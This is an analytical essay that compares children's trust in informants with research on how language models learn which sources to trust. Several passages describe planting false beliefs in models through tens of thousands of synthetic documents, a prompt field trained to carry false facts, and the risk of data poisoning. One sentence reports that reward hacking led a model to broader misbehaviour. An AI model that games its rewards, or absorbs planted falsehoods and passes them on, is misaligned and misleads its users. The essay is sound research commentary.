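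Of 64 four- and five-year-olds, 69% said that the puppet who spoke first had peeked, and 75% said that he knew what was under the last cup. In a later experiment, the puppets disagreed about the last cup, and children tended to believe the one who had made predictions, although nobody had asked them to think about who had peeked. The puppets had the same record and performed the same actions, so only the order could have guided the children. They might have learned that people who speak before looking are worth listening to. But an easier explanation is that they understood why someone who hasn't looked needs to know already to say what is there.

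It is less clear how precisely children track what someone knows. When the experimenter secretly swapped the last animal, 62.5% of children still said that the puppet who had peeked knew what was there. Aboody and colleagues point out that neither puppet knew, so the question had no right answer, and children took about two seconds longer to answer it than the question about peeking. In a follow-up, children chose one puppet to tell about the new animal. Overall, 42% told the puppet who had peeked and 58% told the other, which is consistent with thinking that both were ignorant. But only four of the 15 children tested in person rather than online told the puppet who had peeked, as one would expect if they thought he already knew. Fifteen children are too few to show much.

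Aboody and colleagues also cite evidence on both sides. Preschoolers can regain trust in someone who made mistakes earlier but now has the right information. In another experiment, however, preschoolers failed to distinguish a blindfolded person's errors from those of someone who could see the object.

### Both at once?

Hermes and colleagues explain this mixture with a dual-process account, in which children have two ways of deciding whom to trust. One is fast and automatic, and uses two rules of thumb, which are to believe a single informant and, when there are several, to believe whichever seems better overall. The other is slow and effortful, and involves working out what each person is good at. Children use it when the rules of thumb give no clear answer, provided they have the necessary knowledge, memory and self-control.

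Their best evidence comes from giving the same children two kinds of choice. When one person was strong and the other weak, children chose the strong person both to lift things and to name new objects. When one was accurate and the other inaccurate, they chose the accurate person even to lift a heavy dumbbell. In the second kind of choice, one person was strong and the other knowledgeable, and the children chose the right person for each problem. Children with better executive function (the ability to control one's attention and impulses) did better on this second kind of choice but not on the first.

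One process could produce both patterns, so this evidence is less decisive than it looks. Suppose a child assumes that people who are good at one thing are slightly more likely to be good at others. If she knows only that one person is strong and the other weak, choosing the strong one to name objects is a sensible guess. Once she knows that the weaker person is knowledgeable, she has better evidence and uses it. The second choice also requires her to remember a different fact about each person, which might be why executive function helps.

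Schütte's results also don't fit the dual-process account well. One woman was plainly better than the other, so the automatic rule should have been enough. But the children who gave no reason involving reliability did no better than chance, even in a version with the usual order of events, where 18 of 30 chose the reliable woman's object. With so few children, a weak automatic preference could have gone undetected.

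The account makes testable predictions. Adults who are in a hurry or doing a second task should make the same mistakes as young children. If their mistakes were quite different from those of three-year-olds, that would count strongly against the account. Automatic choices should also be quicker and harder to justify.

In *Who Knows?*, Heyes also thinks there are two kinds of process. In the more sophisticated one, people sometimes hold an explicit rule about who knows best, which they can state and deliberately follow, as a cook follows a recipe. Heyes argues that only humans have such rules and that we learn them from each other, so they should differ between cultures. The evidence is mostly indirect. Children learn from instruction to recall animals by category, and adults learn by talking to each other how to express their confidence usefully. Rules about whom to believe may well spread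 in the same way, but these examples don't establish that they do.

### Informants who mean to mislead

A child who only tracks accuracy will treat liars and ignorant people alike, though they call for different responses. Suppose a sweet is under one of two cups. Someone who is guessing has only a one in sixteen chance of pointing to the wrong cup four times in a row, so a long run of errors suggests that the person knows where the sweet is and is lying. The child does best to ignore someone who is guessing, but to choose the other cup when someone consistently lies.

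Many four-year-olds can take into account that an informant lies. Shafto and colleagues describe an experiment by Mascaro and Sperber in which a puppet looked under both cups and then pointed to one. At first, every four-year-old chose that cup. After an experimenter warned them that the puppet was a "big liar" who always told lies, they chose the other cup about 77% of the time. Three-year-olds kept choosing the cup the puppet pointed to.

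Shafto and colleagues attribute the difference to three-year-olds' stronger expectation that people are helpful. The prior that best fitted the three-year-olds was 0.9, against 0.6 for the four-year-olds. However, they also set the strength of the younger children's expectations by hand, at three times the older children's, and so assumed part of the difference they were looking for. Other evidence does support their explanation, which implies that children who already expect everyone to be helpful learn little from seeing someone be accurate. In an experiment by Corriveau, Meints and Harris, four-year-olds preferred an accurate speaker to one who merely drew attention to objects, while three-year-olds did not distinguish the two.

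But even this prior is too weak to explain why three-year-olds stay gullible for so long. A strength of three gives the expectation about as much weight as three earlier claims. If a child knows that the informant has seen the hiding place, three lies should lower her estimate of the chance of an honest answer from 90% to 45%, and she should stop believing the informant. In the sticker experiment, however, children still believed the informant after eight lies.

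Eaves and Shafto (2016), in *Parameterizing developmental changes in epistemic trust*, extended the model to 24 conditions from 11 studies, whose participants ranged from eight-month-olds to adults. One study was Couillard and Woodward's experiment, in which the misleading adult repeatedly fooled three-year-olds but not four-year-olds. Reasoning about intent clearly changed with age, but reasoning about knowledge did not change appreciably, which is evidence that the two develop separately. However, Eaves and Shafto fitted the priors separately to each condition, which makes a good fit easier to get. They also excluded experiments in which someone described an informant as a liar, because the model would have needed extra assumptions about what the description meant.

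Another possible explanation, which Shafto and colleagues acknowledge, is that three-year-olds don't understand the word "liar". That wouldn't explain why they keep believing someone whose lies they have seen for themselves. They may also lack the self-control to reject a claim. Hermes and colleagues report that children who resist an unreliable informant tend to be older or to have better executive function. Poor self-control can't fully explain the children's trust, because three-year-olds soon learned to resist the misleading arrow in the sticker experiment. But Hermes and colleagues cite an experiment in which many children went on trusting an unreliable coloured light, so the difficulty may not be limited to human informants.

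Real deceivers are harder to catch than these. A competent liar tells the truth most of the time and lies when it benefits her, so her record looks excellent until she lies about something important. Shafto and colleagues leave this case for future work.

### What to expect from a system trained only on text

The associative account transfers most easily to language models, since pretraining is also learning from prediction error. But the errors differ, because a system trained only on text can't compare words with the things they describe. A child notices a bad speaker when the speaker says "house" and she sees an apple. If one source always calls apples houses, the system will soon learn to predict "house" from that source, and the error that would have alerted a child disappears. The system would also tend to trust a new source that resembled the ones that usually agree with everyone else.

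A system that formed general impressions of its sources would carry trust from one subject to another. It might accept a source's medical claims because the source was reliable on astronomy, even if it had no other reason to think the source knew medicine.

A written version of the puppet experiment would test whether a system reasons about what informants know. The system would read two newsletters that correctly name the winners of the last four elections, in the same style and with the same confidence, but one came out the day before each vote and the other the day after. A system that only counts correct claims should trust them equally about the next election, while one that reasons about how each newsletter came to be right should prefer the earlier one. A system that copied Schütte's five-year-olds would also come to doubt what it had already accepted from a source that later proved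 unreliable.

If the dual-process account applied to language models, a model would believe a lone document by default and judge which source to trust mainly when documents conflicted. It should also do better when it has room to reason before answering. Heyes's argument suggests that a model could learn explicit rules about whom to trust, because people write down so many of them. But a model trained on what people write can also learn to recite advice about checking sources without following it when given a false document.

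A source with a strong record and a reason to lie is a useful test of how a system handles deceivers. Suppose a salesman has been accurate about everything except his own product. A system that only tallied his right and wrong claims would still believe him the next time he described that product, unless it kept a separate tally for claims about it.

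## Does training teach a language model which sources to trust?

A document that a user pastes into a conversation influences a language model's answers in that conversation but doesn't change the model's parameters. Training on a document does change them, and the model may repeat the document's claims much later to people who have never seen it. Selective trust during training would mean learning more from some documents than from others, so that a false claim from a careless website affected the model less than the same claim from an encyclopedia.

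Pretraining trains a language model to predict careless websites too, mistakes included, which is a reason to doubt that it teaches the model which sources to trust. But what the model learns from an accurate biography of Cleopatra also helps it predict other texts about her, while an invented biography helps only with texts that repeat the invention. A model could therefore come to learn more from the kinds of text that have helped it predict other texts.

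### Two tags with a record

Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They fine-tuned Pythia, a pretrained model with 2.8 billion parameters, on facts about 4,000 famous people, whose names they replaced with meaningless aliases. Some training texts were questions with answers, such as "What did xyz do?" followed by "Queen". Others were definitions, each made up of a tag (a random six-character string), an alias and the person's name. For example, "qwerty xyz Cleopatra" meant that xyz was Cleopatra.

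The tags stood in for informants. Definitions with one tag always matched the answers elsewhere in the training data, while definitions with the other tag never did. For example, an unreliable definition might identify abc as Socrates when the answers about abc described someone who had lived in the UK. The definitions and the questions were in separate documents, so the model could learn which tag was reliable only by connecting them. It trained on about 1,000 definitions per tag and five answered questions per person, and saw all of this data 20 times.

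In the second stage, the researchers trained the model only on definitions, which covered new aliases and new people. All of these definitions were correct, whichever tag they carried. When the researchers then asked about the new aliases, the model answered better if the definition had carried the reliable tag. They ran the experiment 20 times with fresh tags, aliases and divisions of the people, so a lucky choice of strings can't explain the result. They describe the differences as "small but significant".

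Within each stage, the model learned to predict the reliable and unreliable tags' definitions equally well, but it made more use of the reliable tag's definitions when answering questions. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training on the first set of texts had changed how the model learned from the second.

### Why a tag could change what the model learns

Krasheninnikov and colleagues' main explanation concerns gradients. The gradient of the loss (the penalty for poor predictions) on a text is the direction in which changing the parameters would increase that loss fastest, and training takes a small step the opposite way. If *g*<sub>D</sub> is the gradient for a definition and *g*<sub>Q</sub> is the gradient for a question about the same person, a training step of size *η* on the definition changes the loss on the question by roughly:

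Δ*L*<sub>Q</sub> ≈ −*η* (*g*<sub>D</sub> · *g*<sub>Q</sub>)

When the two gradients point in similar directions, the product in brackets is positive, and learning the definition also improves the answer. When they are at right angles, the product is zero, and the model learns to recite the definition without improving its answer.

The first stage may have moved the parameters to a place where the gradients of definitions and questions are more closely aligned for the reliable tag. The researchers tested a model that had been through only the first stage, using definitions it had not yet seen, and found this closer alignment.

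It is less clear why training would produce this alignment. Training on small batches may favour parameters for which different examples produce updates in similar directions. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues increased the batch size, the effect weakened, and it nearly disappeared when each step used the whole dataset. But the model also got worse at the task overall, so this is weak evidence about the cause.

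The model might instead look up a definition's tag when it answers and disregard the definition if the tag is unreliable. If so, a simple classifier should be able to recover the tag from the model's internal activations, but it could not do so with the standard word order. The model seems to have learned less from definitions with the unreliable tag without keeping a usable record of which tag each one had.

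The effect became noticeable in Pythia models with about a billion parameters and grew with model size, partly because a model can't detect a contradiction until it has learned that Socrates didn't live in the UK. The researchers also found the effect in other models, including the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA2. They found a weak version in a tiny model trained from scratch on number puzzles, so the effect doesn't depend on anything a model learns about sources in pretraining.

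Another experiment varied how reliable the tags were. When each tag was right half the time, the tags had no effect, and the model absorbed definitions according to whether they fitted the answers. The tags had more effect as they became more informative. When the good tag was right 95% of the time and the bad one 5%, the model absorbed the good tag's few false definitions more than the bad tag's few true ones, even though the training data included answers that contradicted those false definitions.

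### How close this comes to a child's experiment

The two stages resemble the two phases of Pasquini's experiments, with familiar objects first and new ones afterwards.

| | Children | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Record of each informant | Names for four familiar objects | Definitions for about 1,000 people, each seen 20 times |
| What the learner can check it against | Words the child already knows | Answers in other training documents |
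| New claims | Two women give one object different names | Each alias has one definition and no rival |
| What the test measures | Whom the child asks and believes, just after hearing both | Answers to questions, with no definition in view |

The children needed far less evidence than the model. Four-year-olds preferred the better of two speakers after four objects, while the model had thousands of answers to compare with the definitions.

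The model's task has no competing source, so it is more like learning from a lone informant, a situation in which young children do badly. But the model did learn less from a lone unreliable source, so it was more selective here than Schmid's two-year-olds, who learned words from both speakers.

The researchers also included definitions with a third tag that had not appeared in the first stage. When they asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with the new tag than on those with the reliable tag. They could not explain this difference, which disappeared when they trained the model on the data from both stages together. Perhaps the 20 passes had tied both familiar tags too closely to the people in the first stage, making it harder for the model to learn new facts presented with either tag.

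Because of the third tag, the experiment is better evidence that training can make a model discount bad sources than that it can make a model trust good ones.

In this experiment, a tag was reliable if it agreed with the rest of the training data, whether or not that data was true. If most of the data repeated a conspiracy theory, a source that repeated it too would look reliable, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that this could make models easy to poison.

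Further experiments by Krestnikov, with models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, suggest that the worry is reasonable. Each mathematics problem had a fixed set of possible wrong solutions, and Krestnikov varied only how the ones in the training text were chosen from that set. When the choice followed a pattern that the models could learn, the right solution's share of the probability fell from about 55% to about 43%. The models still gave the right solution more probability than the wrong solution that fit the pattern.

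### Showing the model where a text came from

The tags are artificial, but real documents have something similar in their web addresses. Developers usually remove these before pretraining, so the model sees only the text. It can still learn a ranking of sources from what people write about them. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) found that, before any later training, every pretrained model tested shifted its answer more towards a professor's claim than towards an unreliable person's.

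It isn't clear what such rankings are based on. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) compared models' preferences among news outlets with how many documents in several large text collections mentioned both the outlet and the phrase "journalistic standards", and found that the two did not match. One phrase is a crude measure of reputation, but the result counts against the idea that models simply favour the outlets whose standards people discuss most.

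In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the name of each document's source website back into the training text. They give the example of text about Tim Cook, the former chief executive of Apple, which ranges from biographies to the joke that "Tim doesn't cook anymore". For the first 90% of pretraining, they placed the site's name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document and trained the model to predict the document but not the name. They removed the names for the last 10% because a model that had always seen them did much worse without them.

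The main gain was efficiency. A model with 1.6 billion parameters averaged 56.7% on ten tests after training on 160 billion tokens. An ordinary model averaged 55.7% after training on the same amount of text and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%.

The addresses also let users steer the model. On a test of common-sense questions, the model scored 60.9% when each question followed the address of a trivia site, and 53.6% when it followed the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive content. Giving worse answers after a 4chan address is different from distrusting 4chan, because the model must have learned what people write there and still be able to draw on it.

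One of the ten tests, TruthfulQA, uses questions that many people answer with popular misconceptions. The score rose from 35.2% to 38.5% with addresses, and to 37.8% with either more text without addresses or more carefully selected text. Each figure comes from a single training run tested on at most 1,000 questions, so chance alone could easily move a score by 1.5 points. The addresses might make a model slightly more truthful, but these figures don't establish that they do so better than more text or better-selected text would.

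Another result makes it doubtful that the model was learning which sites to trust. Gao and colleagues replaced each site's address with a random string, so documents from the same site still shared a label, but the label had no meaning. The average score was again 56.7%. Topic labels written by another model worked almost as well. The benefit seems to come from knowing which documents belong together. The team suggests that the model might learn to give more weight to useful groups, as with the tags, or might organise what it learns better without judging the quality of any group.

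### Marking the good data

Allen-Zhu and Li had already proposed adding site names to training data, based on an experiment with artificial biographies. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), seven-eighths of the training data was junk, and the remaining eighth contained the knowledge they wanted the model to store. When the junk looked like random knowledge, the model stored much less of the useful part unless training lasted far longer. Adding one special token to every useful document recovered much of the loss. With the token, a model that saw each useful fact 300 times stored about as much as one that saw each fact 100 times without junk.

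Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that models can detect which domains are rich in knowledge and learn from these first. They speak of marking "high-credibility data", but the experiment did not involve credibility. The junk wasn't false, and a document was useful because other documents about the same subject appeared often, as Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out. A model that prioritizes marked text because it recurs would give the same priority to a marked falsehood that recurred equally often.

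### When labels don't help

Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, found that labels can do harm. They generated strings of symbols from artificial grammars with five levels of rules. Each level had two possible sets of rules, giving 32 combinations. A label could reveal which set was used at one, three or all five levels. Half of the training strings had labels. They then gave each model the start of an unlabelled string and checked whether the model could complete the string grammatically.

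| Levels revealed in training | 5 symbols given | 10 symbols | 25 symbols | 50 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| Three | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| Five | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

After only five symbols of a string, the models trained with the fullest labels were almost useless because, as their internal activations show, they could hardly tell which grammar had produced it. The model trained without labels often could. A model that can read the grammar off a label gets less practice at working it out from the text. When the models saw more symbols, the problem went away and some labels helped.

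If the same holds for reliability, a model that always saw a site's name during training might become worse at recognising unreliable text when the name is missing. This is a guess extrapolated from results on artificial strings, though tests on real text show part of the same pattern.

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on educational web pages. A model trained on 60 billion tokens with full web addresses matched an ordinary model trained on 100 billion, but only when the test prompts included five worked examples. Without the examples, there was almost no difference (46.9% against 46.7%). They also tried Gao's method of removing the addresses near the end of training, which didn't raise the average score. These results make the size of the benefit uncertain, but they don't refute the original result, because the data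 and tests were different.

Labels that gave each page's quality as a whole number didn't help in that study, and adding them to the addresses removed the addresses' benefit. A follow-up, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), found that a more precise version of the same quality score sped up training about as much as addresses did. Rounding had left only three different labels, because the dataset excluded pages with low scores. Even the precise score is an automatic estimate of how educational a page is, based on another model's ratings, so a well-organised lesson with a wrong date could score highly.

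Developers now use source labels in real models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a model whose training examples began with a line giving the content type, language, domain and source. The stated purpose is to make training more efficient.

Most tests in these studies measure general knowledge and reasoning, so they can't show whether labels made a model learn fewer falsehoods from bad sources. A direct test would repeat Krasheninnikov's experiment with real websites in place of random tags. The model would first train on text in which some sites make errors that it could check against other text. It would then train on new claims from both good and bad sites, and be asked about those claims without seeing the sites' addresses.

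### Implanted facts

Research on implanting false beliefs comes closer to this test, and uses much larger models. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied how deeply a model holds a fact it has been deliberately taught. They began with a detailed description of a world in which a false claim was true, for example that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. Another model then wrote 40,000 documents set in that world, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers. The team fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

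They did this for 24 false facts, one at a time, and the model did more than repeat them. When asked to write code for a smart oven, it used the wrong temperature. It also used the false facts in rough estimates that depended on them only indirectly. The beliefs mostly persisted when the model was warned that it had just trained on something false and should answer from common sense, and when another model pointed out contradictions in a four-turn debate. Giving a different model, Qwen3-32B, more room to reason made almost no difference.

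The exceptions were claims that contradicted basic knowledge. A model that had learned an inverse cube law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The team could roughly predict how well a model would learn a false fact from the probability the original model assigned to it, which accounted for about 60% of the variation on most of their tests.

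This is the closest thing in training to judging a claim's content rather than its speaker. The infants on the slopes treated their mothers' advice in much the same way. The model is much easier to influence, however, since even the absurd claims had some effect on its behaviour.

Slocum and colleagues, citing Krasheninnikov's work, tested whether models learn more from sources that look trustworthy. They rewrote the documents so that the false claims came from well-known people and institutions, from invented ones, or from no named source. The model absorbed the false facts about equally well in all three versions. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened some of the beliefs, but it also made the documents more generic. Whether the documents agreed with each other and stated the claim clearly mattered more than how trustworthy the source looked.

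This result is consistent with the tag experiment, because the tags had a record that the model could check, while the famous institutions had only their reputations, and nothing in the training showed that one set of documents was less accurate than another. The volume of text may also have hidden a small effect. Training usually began to instill false facts after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, so 40,000 may have been enough to instill them whatever the apparent source. Repeating the comparison with 2,000 documents would be more informative.

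The implanted facts should be treated with some caution as evidence of default trust. A person who read 40,000 consistent documents about baking would have good reason to change her mind about oven temperatures. The model didn't account for the documents all coming from one author, but it had no obvious way to find that out. Training also required it to learn to predict them. It could still have learned them as it learns fiction, without using them to program an oven, but it mostly treated them as fact.

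Some effects of such training are shallow. *Shallow Beliefs* (September 2026) used about 56,000 documents to teach the same 70-billion-parameter model that reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a task to get a high score) is compatible with good behaviour, but reports that reward hacking still led to broader misbehaviour. A model can apparently absorb a claim about baking more thoroughly than a claim about what its own conduct means.

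Training can also teach a model to trust whatever appears in a particular place. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter model on documents about false facts, with each fact stated in a marked field before its document. They then put new false facts in the field. On simple questions, the original model treated these facts as its own knowledge 9% of the time, compared with 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000.

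They also mixed in some true facts, so that the field wouldn't become a sign that what followed was false. That precaution makes sense only if models can learn how often the text after a marker has been true, as the tag experiment found on a small scale. The trust was shallower than with ordinary implanting, and the model gave up more of the false facts when a user pushed back. But this method mostly preserved the model's general ability to tell real things from invented ones, which ordinary implanting damaged.

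### Filtering

Developers mostly deal with bad text by removing it before training. They start with crawls of the web and discard duplicates, boilerplate and pages that fail simple rules. Many then use a classifier to keep the pages most like a trusted collection such as Wikipedia, or a language model to score pages for qualities such as educational value.

Filtering training documents can improve a model's answers. In Gao's comparison, keeping the top 70% of documents raised the TruthfulQA score from 35.2% to 37.8%, although the average over all ten tests rose by only 0.3 points. The same classifier had already filtered the data once, so there was less left to gain.

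Filtering out unreliable sources doesn't teach the model to recognise them. Similarly, an adult who keeps unreliable people away from a child protects her from their mistakes but gives her no practice at recognising such people. In the tag experiment, the model could learn that one tag was unreliable only because its training data included that tag's false definitions alongside the correct answers. The filter's criteria are also fairly shallow. A classifier that selects text resembling Wikipedia will pass a false article written in that style, and the implanted facts show how strongly a consistent set of such articles could affect what a model learns.

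Developers could instead keep the doubtful text and label it. Gao and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers put a quality score before each training text, then prompted the model with a high score to get better output. But in the first stage of the tag experiment, definitions marked with the unreliable tag slightly worsened the model's answers, even though they were always wrong and the model had ample opportunity to learn this. Deletion is safer for claims that developers know to be false. But deleting the much larger amount of text that nobody has checked for accuracy leaves the model with less experience of the kind of source it will meet when it searches the web.

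## Do models weigh sources by reliability when they answer?

When a model answers from documents in its prompt, it can judge their sources only by what the prompt contains and what it learned in training. The experiments most similar to those with children put the source's full track record in the prompt.

### Two forecasters and a river

Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, invented a village where two people, Oren and Teo, forecast the river level every week. A twenty-week log shows each forecast beside the actual level. One forecaster is right 18 times and the other 10, and Guan varied which name had the better record. The prompt then gives a new claim, attributed to the better forecaster, the worse one or nobody, and the model rates from 0 to 100 how likely the claim is to be true.

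All six models that Guan tested gave a new river forecast more credence when it came from the better forecaster. They also chose to consult that forecaster in at least 96% of trials. In the hardest comparison in Pasquini's study, four-year-olds chose to ask the more accurate informant about as often as chance would predict, but unlike the models, they had no written log to refer to.

The log should make a difference of roughly 36 points, provided that both outcomes were equally likely beforehand. Each forecast has two possible outcomes, so someone who is right 10 times out of 20 does no better than chance. If we start each forecaster with one right and one wrong claim, as in the earlier calculation for children, their estimated reliabilities are 19/22 (86%) and 11/22 (50%). Sonnet and Qwen came close to this 36-point gap, while GPT-5 and Llama showed only about half of it.

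The table shows how many more points a claim received when it came from the better forecaster. The last two columns are from a version in which the model answered as a lifelong resident of a village where people believe spirits exist.

| Model | New forecasts | Natural causes | Spiritual causes | Natural, as resident | Spiritual, as resident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 24.5 | 0.3 | 25.0 | 4.6 |
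| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8 | 22.7 | −0.1 | 26.2 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 20.2 | 3.5 | 25.9 | 9.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.2 | 30.3 | 5.8 | 13.1 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.1 | 18.2 | 1.9 | 14.8 | 18.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 15.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 | −0.6 | 4.4 |

The hidden causes were explanations of village events that nobody could check. For example, a recurring fever might come from conditions in the goat pens or from spirits of the burial ground. Five models used the river record when judging claims about natural causes, but hardly at all for spiritual ones. Llama used it only for further forecasts and ignored it even for other facts about the same river.

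The models rated spiritual causes between 0 and 7 before anyone endorsed them, which may have left little room for a forecaster's record to affect the ratings. When the models answered as village residents, their starting ratings were between 26 and 63. The record still had little effect on how Haiku, Sonnet and GPT-5 rated spiritual claims, and DeepSeek showed a smaller gap between the two kinds of claim in the same direction. But the record now affected Qwen's ratings of both kinds, so its original result was probably due to starting near the bottom of the scale.

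Guan suggests that most of these models judge whether a source's record is relevant to a claim. But GPT-5 and DeepSeek gave the better river forecaster as much extra credit on natural causes, such as the claim about goat pens and fevers, as on the river itself. I'd expect a careful judge of relevance to give less extra credit there, since forecasting a river well is little evidence of knowing what causes fevers. Children also carry trust from one kind of knowledge to another.

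The forecaster's stated method affected the models' answers. In one version the better forecaster reads a marked post in the water, and in another a river spirit provides the forecasts. The log is the same in both, but crediting the spirit reduced the forecaster's advantage on natural causes by about 5 to 18 points in every model. In Haiku and Qwen, the advantage fell about as much when the forecaster cited an intuitive sense of the river, so these models may discount any method that nobody can check. When Sonnet answered as a resident, crediting the spirit raised the forecaster's advantage on spiritual claims from 2.0 to 20.8 points. This result somewhat resembles that of the children who preferred the puppet that spoke before looking, although here the forecasters state their method.

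### When the answers are also on view

The models in the river village could not check the new claims, so the two forecasters differed mainly in their records. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) gave a small model mathematics or coding problems, where it could try to check the answers itself. Before solving each problem, the model saw answers from two other models, its "peers". One peer was always right and the other always wrong, both on the current problem and on five earlier ones. The researchers trained the small model by reinforcement learning, rewarding only a correct final answer.

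After training, Qwen 2.5-3B judged its peers' answers directly and had learned very little about the peers themselves. It solved 86.5% of the mathematics problems when it could read its peers' reasoning, compared with 64.9% for a copy trained to work alone. To test whether it was using the peers' histories, the researchers swapped the peers' roles on the last problem, so that the one with the perfect history was now wrong. A model that relied on history should have followed that peer and answered incorrectly. Qwen still solved 81.1% of the mathematics problems, and its score on the coding problems rose slightly.

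Ignoring a peer's history helped Qwen in the swapped test, because it kept Qwen from following a peer that had gone wrong, but it didn't help when both peers were wrong. Qwen's mathematics score then fell to 48.7% when it saw the peers' reasoning and to 5.4% when it saw only their final answers. A model of the same size working alone could solve well over half of these problems, so Qwen was mostly choosing between its peers' answers. The percentages imply that the mathematics test had only 37 problems, which makes small differences unreliable, but the fall to two correct answers is large.

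Training on final answers failed to teach the models to use the record, probably because it gave them an easier way to earn the reward. If a peer's reasoning looks sound, a model can copy its answer without reading five old problems. Zhou and colleagues therefore split the task into two stages. In the first, the model gets only the history and writes a short profile of each peer. In the second, it gets the profiles, the new problem and the peers' answers, but not the history. The researchers also gave the model a point for correctly naming the reliable peer at the end of the first stage.

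With only final answers visible, splitting the task raised Qwen's mathematics score from 73.0% to 75.7%, and the reward for naming the reliable peer raised it to 81.1%. With reasoning visible, the full method reached 100%, but one peer was always right, so a model could get full marks by finding and copying that peer.

When Qwen worked in a single stage, the naming reward lowered its mathematics score from 73.0% to 62.2% and its coding score from 75.7% to 55.4%. The model could earn the reward by guessing from the current answers which peer was reliable, which is the shortcut the researchers wanted to remove. Hiding the current problem during the first stage means the model can judge reliability only from the history.

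Larger models did better with the two stages and needed no extra training. In one test of 40 difficult science questions, three of four peers gave subtly wrong answers. GPT-5.2 scored 92.5% without the history and 97.5% with the history and two stages, a gain of two answers. Gemini 3 Pro went from 90% to 100%, a gain of four. The history and the two stages were added together, so the test doesn't show how much each one helped.

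The remedy makes models rely on peers' past records, even when those records no longer apply. When Zhou and colleagues swapped the peers' roles after Gemini 3 Flash had written its profiles, the model's score fell by more than 40%. They acknowledge the danger that a peer may earn trust and later fail or become compromised, which is the same problem that the competent liar poses.

### News outlets without a log

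Users seldom supply a log of an outlet's past claims, so a model must judge the outlet's reliability from what it already knows. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, measured how well models do this. They ask a model a question with a numerical answer, such as the percentage of Americans who gave a certain survey response in 1973. They then tell the model that a named news outlet reports a certain number, and ask for its answer again. The outlet's number is the true answer multiplied by a third, a half, one, two or three.

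The model's shift is the distance between its two answers. The main measure is the rank correlation between this shift and the outlet's reliability, which is scored by combining several published ratings. A correlation of 1 would mean more reliable outlets always produced larger shifts, and 0 would mean reliability made no difference.

Across 132 outlets and 13 models, the correlations ranged from 0.019 for Qwen2.5-14B to 0.06 for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. GPT-5, the newest model in the test, scored 0.032. An outlet's popularity had about twice as much influence as its reliability (0.07 against 0.03), but both effects were tiny. The results were similar for two models when the prompt said the model had found and verified the claim on the web.

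These correlations may slightly understate the models' abilities, because the measure pools questions whose answers differ enormously in size, which could hide a real effect of the source. But when Ashkinaze and colleagues compared pairs of outlets on the same question with the same distortion, the more reliable outlet produced the larger shift only 51% or 52% of the time, counting ties as half.

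A better objection is that four of the five multipliers make the claim badly wrong. If someone tells you that a respected newspaper reported that spiders have 24 legs, you should doubt that the newspaper reported it. It is similarly reasonable for a model that can already answer the question correctly to ignore the outlet's name. But this objection doesn't apply to questions the models couldn't answer on their own, and they used outside information worst on those. The more accurate a model already was on a set of questions, the better it moved towards true claims and away from false ones. The infants on the slopes, by contrast, used their mothers' advice well in just the cases where they couldn't judge for themselves.

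Newer and larger models were better at judging the claim itself but no better at judging the outlet. When an outlet contradicted a correct answer, GPT-5 kept the answer 92% of the time, compared with 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that stronger reasoning helps a model notice an implausible number, while judging an outlet takes specific knowledge that training may not provide.

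A model can fail here because it misjudges the outlet or because it judges the outlet correctly but doesn't use that judgement. To distinguish the two, the researchers had models rate each outlet's reliability before answering again. These ratings correlated at 0.41 with the published ones, so they were only partly accurate. The models' shifts correlated at 0.46 with their own ratings. That correlation was much stronger than before, but the prompt had told the models to move more for outlets they rated highly, and they still did so inconsistently. Similarly, many of the children in Schütte's experiment knew which woman was better at naming things but didn't act on it.

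### Copying from fan fiction

Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, found a wider gap between models' ability to describe a source and their use of it. They invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters, then had a model write documents about them in the style of sources such as an encyclopedia, a newspaper, the message board 4chan and a fan fiction site, each with a matching web address. Since the subjects were fictional, a model could get information about them only from the documents.

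In one task, the model had to answer a question when the only relevant document it saw was dubious. The instructions were to ignore untrustworthy sources and to say "I don't know" if there was no reliable information. In another task, a trustworthy document gave a slightly different answer from the dubious one. The table shows how often models failed to give the right response when the dubious document came from 4chan.

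| Model | 4chan document alone | Encyclopedia Britannica disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.5% | 18.3% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 10.3% |
| o4-mini | 95.8% | 1.3% |
| o3 | 99.2% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.3% | 2.7% |

OpenAI's o3 almost always gave the encyclopedia's answer when it conflicted with 4chan's, but almost always repeated 4chan's answer when that was the only source. This is much like the three-year-olds who prefer the more reliable of two speakers but believe an unreliable one who speaks alone. A test with only conflicting documents would have made o3 look very good at judging reliability.

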